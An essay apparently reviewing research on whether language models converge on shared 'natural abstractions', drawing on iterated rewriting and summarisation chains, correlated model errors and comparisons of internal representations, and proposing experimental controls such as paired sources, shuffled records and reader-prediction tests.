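One source text was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to somebody who had mocked his service. After 50 rounds of continuing the text, GPT-3.5 was writing a tender farewell to a dead friend. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration from the text, it was writing a homily on authentic relationships. The rephrased version still contained the dispute, Vietnam and the missing apology, but the insults had become complaints about a "lack of empathy" and "insincerity". The style changed in all three chains, but only rephrasing, which required the model to keep the meaning, preserved the subject.

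Ghafouri and Ferrara found an equally strong attractor for confidence. They wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absolutely certain, and ran 100 chains from each. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts initially spanned 4.8 points, but after 100 rounds they spanned 0.6, with an average near 4.4. The model had made the tentative texts more confident and the confident ones more tentative. The starting text still had a small effect, as chains from assertive texts ended at 4.54 on average and those from tentative texts at 4.29.

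The final level of confidence therefore comes mostly from the model and the prompt, but it may still reflect what the model has learned. Perhaps Gemini writes about everything at a confidence level near 4.4, or perhaps 4.4 is roughly its confidence in these particular claims about sweeteners. Repeating the experiment with a well-established fact and a wild speculation could distinguish these explanations. If both ended near 4.4, the attractor would be a matter of style, whereas widely separated final levels would reflect the model's confidence in each claim.

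Repeated rewriting also changes how a text presents disagreement. Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains from a balanced account of three perspectives on data privacy. By the end, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. The model increasingly wrote about frameworks, pillars and principles instead. This changes the content as well as the style, because a reader of the final text would often not learn that people disagree.

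### Which facts survive

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked individual facts. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, marked 26 details in it, and ran 100 chains. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details remained after 100 rounds, and most of the losses came in the first 20. The text shrank to about 50 words, although the instruction set no length limit.

Some kinds of detail lasted far longer than others. The city's name survived in every chain, mention of the city council in half of them, and the result of the council's vote in 30%. The project's cost was also durable. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within a few rounds. The researchers expressed these differences as half-lives, the number of rounds after which half the chains had lost a detail. Hedges had a half-life of one round, which corresponds to a retention rate of 0.5 per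 round. For dates, vote counts and people's names, the half-life ranged from 7 to 57 rounds, or retention rates of about 0.91 to 0.99. These rates are close to the invented ones in the earlier illustration of the telephone theorem, so repeated rewriting can separate durable facts from fragile ones.

But how long a fact survives in these chains is a poor guide to whether it belongs in an abstraction, because durability doesn't clearly separate important facts from unimportant ones. Someone predicting whether the libraries would open on time would care about a councilman's warning that the schedule was unrealistic, and about an earlier project that had gone 40% over budget. Both belong to categories that disappeared quickly. The name of the city always survived, though it would usually be much less help.

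Whether a fact survives also depends on what else is in the text. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the model arguments about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses. When the environmental argument was the only one in the text, an average of 34% of its main points survived. When it appeared with three others, only 14% did. Arguments that people readily think of, such as the cost of housing, survived better than less obvious ones, but mainly when the text contained several arguments. An experimenter should therefore test the same fact in several different documents.

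Measuring similarity with embeddings can hide these losses. By the end of the library chains, the texts had lost two-thirds of the details, yet their embeddings still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the original's. Embeddings capture the topic of a text much better than its details, so two models' final summaries may have similar embeddings only because both are about libraries.

Counting surviving details has a different weakness, which is that a detail can survive but refer to something else. In an example from Mohamed and colleagues, a news item reported that a lorry driver had to pay a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After Llama had translated the story into Thai and back 100 times, the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. A search for the number 50,000 would count it as preserved, although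 it had changed from the value of the car to the amount of compensation.

Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore, which splits a text into small factual statements and uses another model to find what share of them the original supports. It detects invented facts but not omissions, because a text consisting of one true statement would get a perfect score. Omissions lower the count of surviving details, but inventions don't affect that count. A summarisation test needs both measures, since a model may leave out a fact in one round and make up a replacement in another.

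Neither measure shows whether the remaining information is enough to predict anything. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs at Million-Note Scale* (2026) tests this more directly. A language model rephrased hospital notes five times in succession, and after each round the researchers trained new models to make predictions from the latest version. Predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital stayed about as accurate throughout. Predictions of diagnostic codes gradually became less accurate, sometimes by a large margin, because the notes lost fine clinical detail.

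This pattern could support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a broad future outcome remained predictable while local details faded, but returning to hospital is a single yes-or-no question, and its answer may never have depended on much of the note. The result shows that a summary can be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another. Experimenters therefore need to choose their questions before running the chains, because otherwise they could easily select the ones that the final summaries happen to answer.

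Readers' approval can't replace such a check. People who read the final texts from Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

### Instructions and length limits

The exact wording of an instruction seems to matter less than how much freedom it gives the model. Perez and colleagues tried five wordings of each instruction with Llama 3 8B and found attractors of similar strength and position. They also asked the same model to write a new text with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Giving it more freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length. Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that stricter prompts preserved more of the original facts in translation chains.

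A model asked for a summary must not change the subject or invent facts, but it can choose what to leave out, and a shorter length limit gives it more freedom to choose. The experiments on freedom suggest that shorter limits would make the model's own preferences more visible in which facts it keeps, even if the topic stayed the same. No experiment in this group tested this by varying the length limit.

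How an experimenter enforces the word limit can also determine what survives. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a model that kept a summary of what it knew about a user and rewrote it after each session to add new material. One fact, the user's loyalty to a skincare brand, was at word 136 of 340 in session 8 and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. The next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time, and the fact was lost.

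This differs from a summarisation chain, which adds no new material, but the same problem could arise wherever software cuts off text that is too long. An experimenter should ask the model for a shorter version instead. It would also help to run chains from several versions of the source with the paragraphs in different orders, to check whether a fact survives only when it appears near the beginning.

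### Whether different models reach the same end

All the models that Perez and colleagues tested removed toxic language, but they differed in how they changed length and positivity. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The attractor for positivity was an estimated 0.2 to 0.7 lower for Llama 3 8B than for GPT-4o mini, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even where models share an attractor, the subject matter may have little influence on it. Fine-tuning two models to follow instructions, for example, moved their attractors for length and difficulty.

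Wang and colleagues had four models take turns within one chain and found that the two-step cycle persisted. Paraphrases by other models also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B as the chain went on. The researchers concluded that the models drift towards a shared optimum. However, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because each model starts from text that the others have already shaped. Running each model in its own chain would be a better test.

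Mohamed and colleagues found that mixing models had no consistent effect. When translating through French, Llama and Mistral together distorted texts more than either did alone. With Thai, the pair did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Three more complicated chains, with two or three models and two or four intermediate languages, all ended with a factual score of 0.04. The scores matched because almost nothing accurate was left in any of the texts. A summarisation test could produce equally meaningless agreement if its chains ran for too long.

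Wu and colleagues ran their chains with a single model, as did Ghafouri and Ferrara. So the most detailed evidence about which facts survive comes from Gemini 3.0 Flash alone. The experiments with several models measured style, wording or overall accuracy, and none compared the models' final texts fact by fact.

### Chains of people

In 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced experiments in which people form a chain and each person retells the previous person's version of a story. According to Ghafouri and Ferrara's summary of the research since then, human retellings become simpler and more alike, and they leave out expressions of doubt and mentions of sources. Emotional content spreads especially well.

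Like people, Gemini simplified texts and dropped quotations and attributions. According to Perez and colleagues, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found in 2023 that chains of language models favour much the same content as human chains, including gender stereotypes, threats, social information and negative news. People tend to make claims more certain as they repeat them, but Gemini moved both tentative and confident texts towards moderate certainty. It also muted emotions that help stories to spread among people. This is compatible with favouring threats and negative news, because a model can keep that content while describing it less emotionally.

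A measure that mixed tone with content might show a large difference between human and model chains even if both kept the same facts. An experimenter would do better to list the facts that survive in each group and compare only those.

### What a summarisation test would probably find

Suppose several current models repeatedly summarise the account of the flask that burst in at most 100 words. The experiments suggest that the content would change most in the first few rounds and little after about 20, though the wording might keep alternating. The final texts would probably be calm and moderately confident, whatever the tone of the source. Most would mention the flask, the burst and perhaps the laboratory. If the account included a remark by the technician that the pressure gauge might be reading too low, the final texts would probably omit it.

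That remark could be the most useful sentence in the account for predicting whether the next flask will burst. An experimenter could test whether summarisation loses this information by writing two versions of the source that differ only in the state of the gauge. If the final summaries are indistinguishable, the chains have discarded information that matters at a distance. If they differ, another model could read them and predict what will happen to a second flask. The experimenter could also state the fault plainly in one pair of sources and with hedging in another, to see whether its importance or its wording determines whether it stays in the summaries.

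Existing results give little basis for predicting how much separate models would agree on content. Suppose a source has 26 details and two models each keep nine. If they chose at random, they would have about three in common on average (9 × 9 / 26 ≈ 3.1). Seven in common would be far above chance, but two models that both favour places and sums of money would also share many details, even if neither had identified what mattered. A fairer test would measure whether the models agree more than the type and position of each detail in the document would predict.

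## Why models may agree on a summary for other reasons

If chains run by different models all end with the same few facts about the burst flask, the natural abstraction hypothesis is only one possible explanation. The models may have learned from the same text, they may share summarising habits, or their summaries may only look alike on the chosen measure of similarity. The experimenter could check for most of these with controls, but has to plan them before running the chains. The test can also miss a shared abstraction, because models that have one may still write different summaries.

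### High similarity scores for different content

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that language models give similar answers. They gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity between the embeddings of different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Some answers matched word for word. For example, two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

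Those scores mean little until we know how similar two answers would be if they expressed different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this with answers that the original researchers had shared. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same request had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Answering the same request therefore accounts for much of the similarity between models.

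Some of the effect remained in this stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8.

In a summarisation test, every final text about the flask has the same source and follows the same prompt, so high similarity is almost guaranteed. It is more useful to compare these texts with summaries of the same source that keep different facts. Shared style seems to matter less than shared topic. Answers to unrelated requests were hardly more similar when one model wrote both (0.111) than when different models wrote them (0.109). Style might still raise the scores of texts on the same topic, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not tell whether it did because they had no comparable answers by people.

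Labelling the content directly shows more clearly what models agree on than plotting embeddings does. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the metaphors about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 of the original answers and note what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, so the models did agree strongly, but on one metaphor rather than the two that the embeddings suggested. The equivalent for summaries is to list the facts in each final text, as the earlier experiments on rewriting also suggest.

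Counting shared facts also requires a baseline. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that agreement is excessive only relative to some assumption about what independent answers would look like, and that different reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions. For example, two models will agree on an exam more than their average scores predict simply because some questions are harder than others.

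The same happens with summaries. In the earlier example, two models that each kept nine of 26 details at random would share about three. Suppose instead that eight of the details are places and sums of money, which every model keeps with probability 0.8, and that every model keeps each of the other 18 with probability 0.15. Each model still keeps about nine details, but two models that choose independently now share

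8 × 0.8² + 18 × 0.15² ≈ 5.5

of them. An experimenter who expected three would take this as evidence of a common abstraction, although the models share only a liking for places and money.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies the mistakes that models share. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide, and counts only the agreement beyond that. An experimenter could estimate in the same way how often two summaries would both keep a given detail. Agreement above that estimate would reveal pairs of models that are unusually closely related, perhaps because one company made both. But the estimate already reflects everything the whole group has in common, including a natural abstraction if there is one, so this method can't explain why the whole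 group agrees.

### Shared training

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common bias than shared correct answers, which the facts alone may explain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and different questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

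Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The best models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

Part of this pattern could come from the questions. Accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Neither possibility makes consensus a safer guide to the truth. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on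 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An experimenter who kept only the facts found in most summaries could likewise make the result worse.

Some high correlations are weaker evidence of shared bias than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and all three models face the same outcomes. If one forecaster gave every event a probability of 60% and another gave every event 70%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Surprising events alone would produce much of the correlation, even if the models had nothing else in common.

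The shared tendencies could come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, or from post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that similar answers probably originate in pretraining. In their experiments, training on examples of instructions and answers could reveal or strengthen a tendency towards similar answers, but could not create one. They also produced the same narrowing of answers in base models, which have had no post-training, by changing only the prompt. Running the summarisation test on base models would therefore remove some of the shared habits, but probably not their source.

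Models trained on similar text could all make the same stable error about the flask. Suppose that most accident reports on the web attribute the bursting of sealed containers to excess pressure. If the source mentions a crack in the glass only briefly, every model may drop the crack and give pressure as the cause in its final summary. Paired sources, like those proposed for the faulty gauge, would reveal this error if one attributed the burst to the crack, the other attributed it to pressure, and both led to the same final summary.

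### Human vocabulary

A summary in English has to use concepts that English speakers can express, so finding only human concepts in the final texts is no evidence for human-compatibility, the claim that systems converge on the abstractions people use. The model may compute with something quite different and write down the nearest human equivalent.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines conceptualise the world differently and need new words to communicate. One of their examples is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, has no name. In response to the view that larger models will come to share all human concepts, they argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen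 the gap, because people don't yet have the concepts behind those abilities.

One of their other examples partly favours convergence. Researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn a concept that human language lacks. That would fit a broader version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which people can learn the same abstractions, better than the claim that they already use them.

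It may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary words, given enough of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this but object that long descriptions are hard to use. The 100-word limit in a summarisation chain makes this problem worse, because an abstraction without a name takes more words to describe than one with a name. This gives familiar concepts an advantage unrelated to how well they predict anything.

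Suppose the source describes 40 spherical flasks of different sizes, some of which burst. Whether a flask bursts depends on the stress in the glass, which for a thin wall is about pr/2t, where p is the excess pressure inside, r is the radius and t is the wall's thickness. Pressure alone is a poor guide, because a large, thin flask can burst at a pressure that a small, thick one survives. A model might still write that "high pressure caused several flasks to burst", because this is short and familiar. If five models all wrote it, they would agree on a human concept, pressure, and omit the better abstraction, stress. Researchers could detect the omission by asking readers of the summary to rank new flasks by how likely they are to burst.

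Models may also use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to the vocabulary of Google's model Gemma. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, so that asking for an answer described by it produced a single sentence. They then asked Gemma for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked the original model for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median reply from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people would not.

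Gemma and Gemini come from the same company and may have been trained on similar data, so the result doesn't show that all models share such meanings. The word was also an instruction, and a summary may not contain anything comparable. But the result does show that one model can respond correctly to another's words without taking them in their ordinary sense. If a second model answers questions well after reading a summary, it may be using information that a human reader would miss.

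In the same study, the researchers replaced the invented word with the model's own description of it and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. Full descriptions in English reproduced an average of 83% of the intended change across seven simple concepts, while the first single-word synonym reproduced 25%. An experimenter could adapt this as a control by replacing phrases in a final summary with paraphrases that people consider equivalent. If a model's answers change, the original phrases conveyed something to the model that the paraphrases did not.

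### Habits of summary writing

Models also learn what summaries usually look like. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. Most models drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

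This habit is a particular problem here because a broad conclusion looks like an abstraction. Suppose one report describes scratched flasks that burst when a technician heated them to 200 °C, and another describes old flasks of a particular make that burst at 300 °C. Repeated summarisation could reduce both to "heating sealed flasks can make them burst". This statement is true, general and stable, and several models may produce it. But it omits the scratches and the make, which someone would need to know to predict which flask will burst next.

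Every abstraction leaves out details, so a summary isn't wrong merely because it is general. The experimenter has to find out whether the missing conditions matter, for example by writing pairs of sources that differ only in scope. In one source, every heated flask bursts, while in the other only the scratched ones do. A summariser that preserves useful information should summarise the two differently.

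Models may also agree because they favour the start of a text. News reports usually begin with the most important facts, so a model could write a reasonable summary by keeping the opening and discarding the rest. Several models with this habit would agree on almost any news report. Changing the order of the paragraphs, as suggested earlier, would reveal this habit, but a story can become hard to follow if effects come before their causes. Instrument readings from different flasks have no natural order, so shuffling them would be a cleaner test.

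The type of document may also affect which facts a model keeps. An accident report usually states what happened, where, and whether anybody was hurt, and a model may select those facts for that reason. To test this, the experimenter could present the same information as an accident report, a letter and a page of laboratory notes. If the surviving facts depend on the format, it would be a mistake to attribute their selection to the physics of flasks.

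The length of the summaries also affects how much models appear to agree. Two models that each keep nine of 26 details at random share about 35% of their details, while two that each keep 20 share about 77%. The experimenter can therefore compare scores from different length limits only after subtracting the agreement expected by chance at each length.

### Stating a concept without being able to use it

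The convergence claim is about the summaries that systems learn and use. A model may state a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe this failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a correct definition is weaker evidence that they understand the concept.

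Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For instance, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then failed to complete a poem that followed it.

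In another test, each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 means complete consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, o3-mini 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. Not all of these models were inconsistent in this way, even though they date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. The researchers also used examples, rather than people's test scores, to argue that someone who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes.

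The tasks would transfer well to a summarisation test. After a model ends its chain with "rising pressure burst the flask", the experimenter could ask it to predict which of several new flasks will burst, change the original account so that the flask survives, and invent another accident with the same cause. The experimenter should score the answers against known physics, because a model's assessment of its own answers may be unreliable. If the models agree on the sentence but make different predictions about new flasks, they may have little in common beyond the wording.

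A failure on these tasks would count against convergence more than against abstractability, the claim that a compact summary of the system exists. A summary can contain useful information even if the model that wrote it can't use it. Another model, or a person, might use the same summary to predict the new accidents correctly.

### Missed agreement

Models can agree on a summary without sharing a natural abstraction, but a poorly designed test could also show disagreement when they do share one.

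Random variation is the simplest cause of disagreement between summaries. If a fact has a 50% chance of surviving each complete chain, two chains run with the same model will disagree about it half the time. With only one chain per model, this variation would look like a difference between models. With 50 chains per model, the estimated survival rate of such a fact would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the estimated difference between two models would have a standard error of about 10. The experimenter should also measure how much each model's summaries vary between chains, and only count disagreement between models that exceeds this variation.

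Prompt wording may affect measured differences even when it barely changes the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried six ways of asking 15 models for metaphors. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how varied the embeddings were more than tripled. But the effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Perez and colleagues found that rewording an instruction made little difference to attractors in one model, but two models may interpret the same wording differently. Running the chains with several wordings, chosen in advance, would show whether a disagreement appears with only one prompt.

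A tight length limit can make models' summaries differ even when the models share an abstraction. Suppose predicting which flasks burst requires eight numbers, perhaps the strengths of eight types of glass, and the summary has room for only four. Two models that each chose four at random would have two in common on average, although both might have kept all eight in a longer text. If agreement beyond chance rises as the experimenter relaxes the limit, lack of space probably caused the earlier disagreement.

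Some sources have several equally good summaries. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of answers to an open-ended request, the judges often disagreed about which answer was better. Two good summaries may even share no stated facts. If a rigid flask of air is sealed at 20 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, heating it to about 313 °C doubles the pressure. One model might report the new temperature and another the new pressure. Counting shared facts would show no agreement, but a reader who knew how the flask was sealed could calculate either number from the other.

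Comparing what the summaries allow a reader to predict would solve that problem. The comparison would still fail if the models had chosen different shared abstractions from the same source, for example if one gave the cause of the accident and the other the cost of the damage. Chan, Lang and Jenner's version of the hypothesis allows for such different choices. Asking both models for whatever would help to predict one particular outcome makes different choices less likely, but it also tells the models what to look for.

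### How well the controls work

Choosing an unfamiliar subject may do little to reduce the influence of shared training. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared the output of four families of language models on 300 writing systems. All four overestimated and underestimated the same features, and their errors were correlated almost as strongly as measurement noise allowed. The study attributes this to the one thing the models clearly had in common, their training on the same web. When a model has little specific knowledge of a subject, it may depend more on shared expectations, as the theory of iterated learning would suggest.

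A subject that contradicts those expectations is a better choice than a merely obscure one. The source could describe an invented material that becomes stronger when hot, so containers made of it burst as they cool. If this relationship is preserved in the summaries, it must have come from the source. If heating is given as the cause in all of them instead, the experimenter has found a prior that the models share.

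Using models from different companies is only a weak control for shared training data, as the models' shared mistakes show. A stronger control would be to train models on collections of text with no documents in common, preferably in different languages and about different places. That would remove the effects of shared documents and of some local writing conventions. However, the people who wrote the texts would still have similar bodies, senses and interests. Training the models would also be expensive, and low cost is one of the main attractions of the summarisation test.

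Shuffling the source takes much less work and can be more informative, depending on what the experimenter shuffles. Moving sentences around tests whether position influences the summary. Swapping the pressure readings between 40 flask records tests more, because it keeps every word and number but destroys the relationship between pressure and bursting. If a summary of the shuffled records still blames high pressure, that claim can't have come from the data. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that agreement about the relationship will fall after the swap, whereas agreement that comes from a shared habit of mentioning pressure should survive it. A model may respond differently to records that make no physical sense, so the swapped readings need to stay plausible for each flask.

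Chains written by people provide a comparison that the other controls lack. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after the researchers allowed for the structure of the answers. If the same were true of summaries, some of the agreement between models would not be found among people. But the difference could be much smaller for summaries, because creativity tests reward unusual answers and summarising does not.

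It is now hard to find people who write without a language model's help. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online, suspected that language models had written most of them, and left them out of their results. Supervised sessions would reduce this risk but cost more. Even then, a match between people and models would be weak evidence, because the models learned from human writing.

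The most useful control is probably to ask readers questions they can answer only with the help of the final summary. Their answers expose empty generalisations, omitted conditions and facts that survive without being informative. They can also show that two differently worded summaries are equivalent. Readers should first answer without any summary, so that the experimenter can subtract what they already knew or could guess. "Did the flask burst?" is a poor question if nearly every reader would say yes without the summary.

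A reader model from the same family as the summariser may share its private meanings and mistaken expectations, which is a reason to include human readers and unrelated models. Another model's answers should not serve as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that doing this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company. Scoring against measured outcomes avoids this problem, and simulated worlds can provide as many outcomes as an experimenter needs.

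If agreement survived all of these controls, it would be good evidence that current language models extract similar and useful information from the same sources. But the natural abstraction hypothesis might not explain the agreement. The models all learn about the world through records that people chose to make, so they may share human priorities that a different kind of mind would lack. Most of them also have similar architectures and began by learning to predict text, and the convergent abstraction hypothesis emphasises local conditions like these. And as long as the summaries are in a human language, the test can't detect an abstraction that the models share but can't put briefly into words.

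None of these controls can measure correspondence, even those that require the models to apply what they wrote. Measuring it still requires comparing the models' internal representations.

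## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for shared abstractions by comparing models' internal representations directly. The results so far suggest that representations match across models in which things are broadly alike, but much less in the details. This approach has its own confounds. For example, one common measure gives high similarity scores to networks that have learned nothing.

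### Measuring similarity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To compare two models, researchers give both the same items and check whether items with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. They can't compare the vectors number by number, because the 500th number in one model has no counterpart in the other.

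The simplest method is to count shared neighbours. Suppose the items are 1,024 accident reports. For each report, the researchers find the ten others with the closest vectors in one model, do the same in the other model, and calculate the share that match. A report with three matching neighbours out of ten scores 0.3. The average over all the reports is the models' mutual nearest-neighbour score. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

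Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the vectors themselves:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' vectors, with one row per item and the average vector subtracted from each row. ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and depends mostly on the few directions along which the items vary most. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead lists the distance between every pair of items in each model and correlates the two lists, which makes it more sensitive to fine detail.

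### The platonic representation hypothesis

According to Quanta Magazine, much of the early research on representational similarity covered only computer vision. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims more broadly that neural networks trained in different ways on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and text are two sets of shadows of the same objects, so a model that learns enough about either should end up representing the objects.

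Huh and colleagues expected convergence to increase with scale for three reasons. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and larger networks may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those which did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while weaker models' representations varied more. Vision models were then given 1,024 Wikipedia images, and language models were given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models also represented as similar.

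They also cited model stitching experiments, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network still works, the second model can use the first one's representations. Lenc and Vedaldi did this with image classifiers in 2015 and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

Shallow Review's *Natural Abstractions* lists the platonic hypothesis among the outputs of research on natural abstractions, and the hypothesis resembles the convergence sub-claim. But it does not include the claim that the shared model is small or the claim that it consists of discrete concepts. It is also more demanding in one respect, because it predicts that whole representations will become alike, whereas under the natural abstraction hypothesis two minds could learn different subsets of the same concepts.

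Comparing vision models with language models has a clear advantage over comparing summaries by several language models, because a model trained only on images can't have picked up habits of writing. Some human influence remains, since people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions.

### How high is the baseline?

Similarity scores for internal representations need a baseline, just as scores for summaries do. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models may seem more alike than they are.

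The first is width, the number of entries in each vector. With many entries and few items, two sets of random vectors will match in some directions by chance. For CKA, this false similarity grows roughly with the number of entries divided by the number of items. That ratio reached 8 in the models Huh and colleagues compared. The neighbour score is hardly affected, because its baseline depends only on the number of neighbours and items.

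The second reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 40 layers each give 1,600 chances of a high score, compared with 100 for two models with ten layers each.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each image's vector was paired with the vector of a random caption. They repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions, and found the score that only 5% of them exceeded. If this threshold is τ and the real score is s, the calibrated score is

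max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For instance, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them or the overall shape of the arrangement.

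Shuffling doesn't remove every kind of uninteresting similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models averaged 0.612. The random networks had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must have come from their design, their shared input texts and CKA's baseline.

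Even a random network may give similar vectors to two texts that share many words. The shuffling test would not rule out this similarity, because it depends on matching each text with itself. Researchers who compare language models therefore need random networks as a second baseline. The problem is probably smaller when they compare images with captions, which have no words or pixels in common.

### Coarse and fine agreement

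The neighbour score survived calibration, but 1,024 items may be too few to show much about whether the models agree on details. In a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing else is similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how models can reasonably choose different neighbours in a large collection. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may match it with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

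Koepke and colleagues tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 candidates, an average of 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours matched, but with 15 million candidates only 0.8% did. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still matched on 35% to 62% of neighbours in collections of this size. When each item's neighbours were defined as the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between the vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two models therefore agree on broad groups of items but not on the order within them.

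The link between alignment and ability also weakened. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models did not follow the trend Huh and colleagues had found. A line fitted to the original models predicted the alignment of the recent ones worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures of how well a model predicts text.

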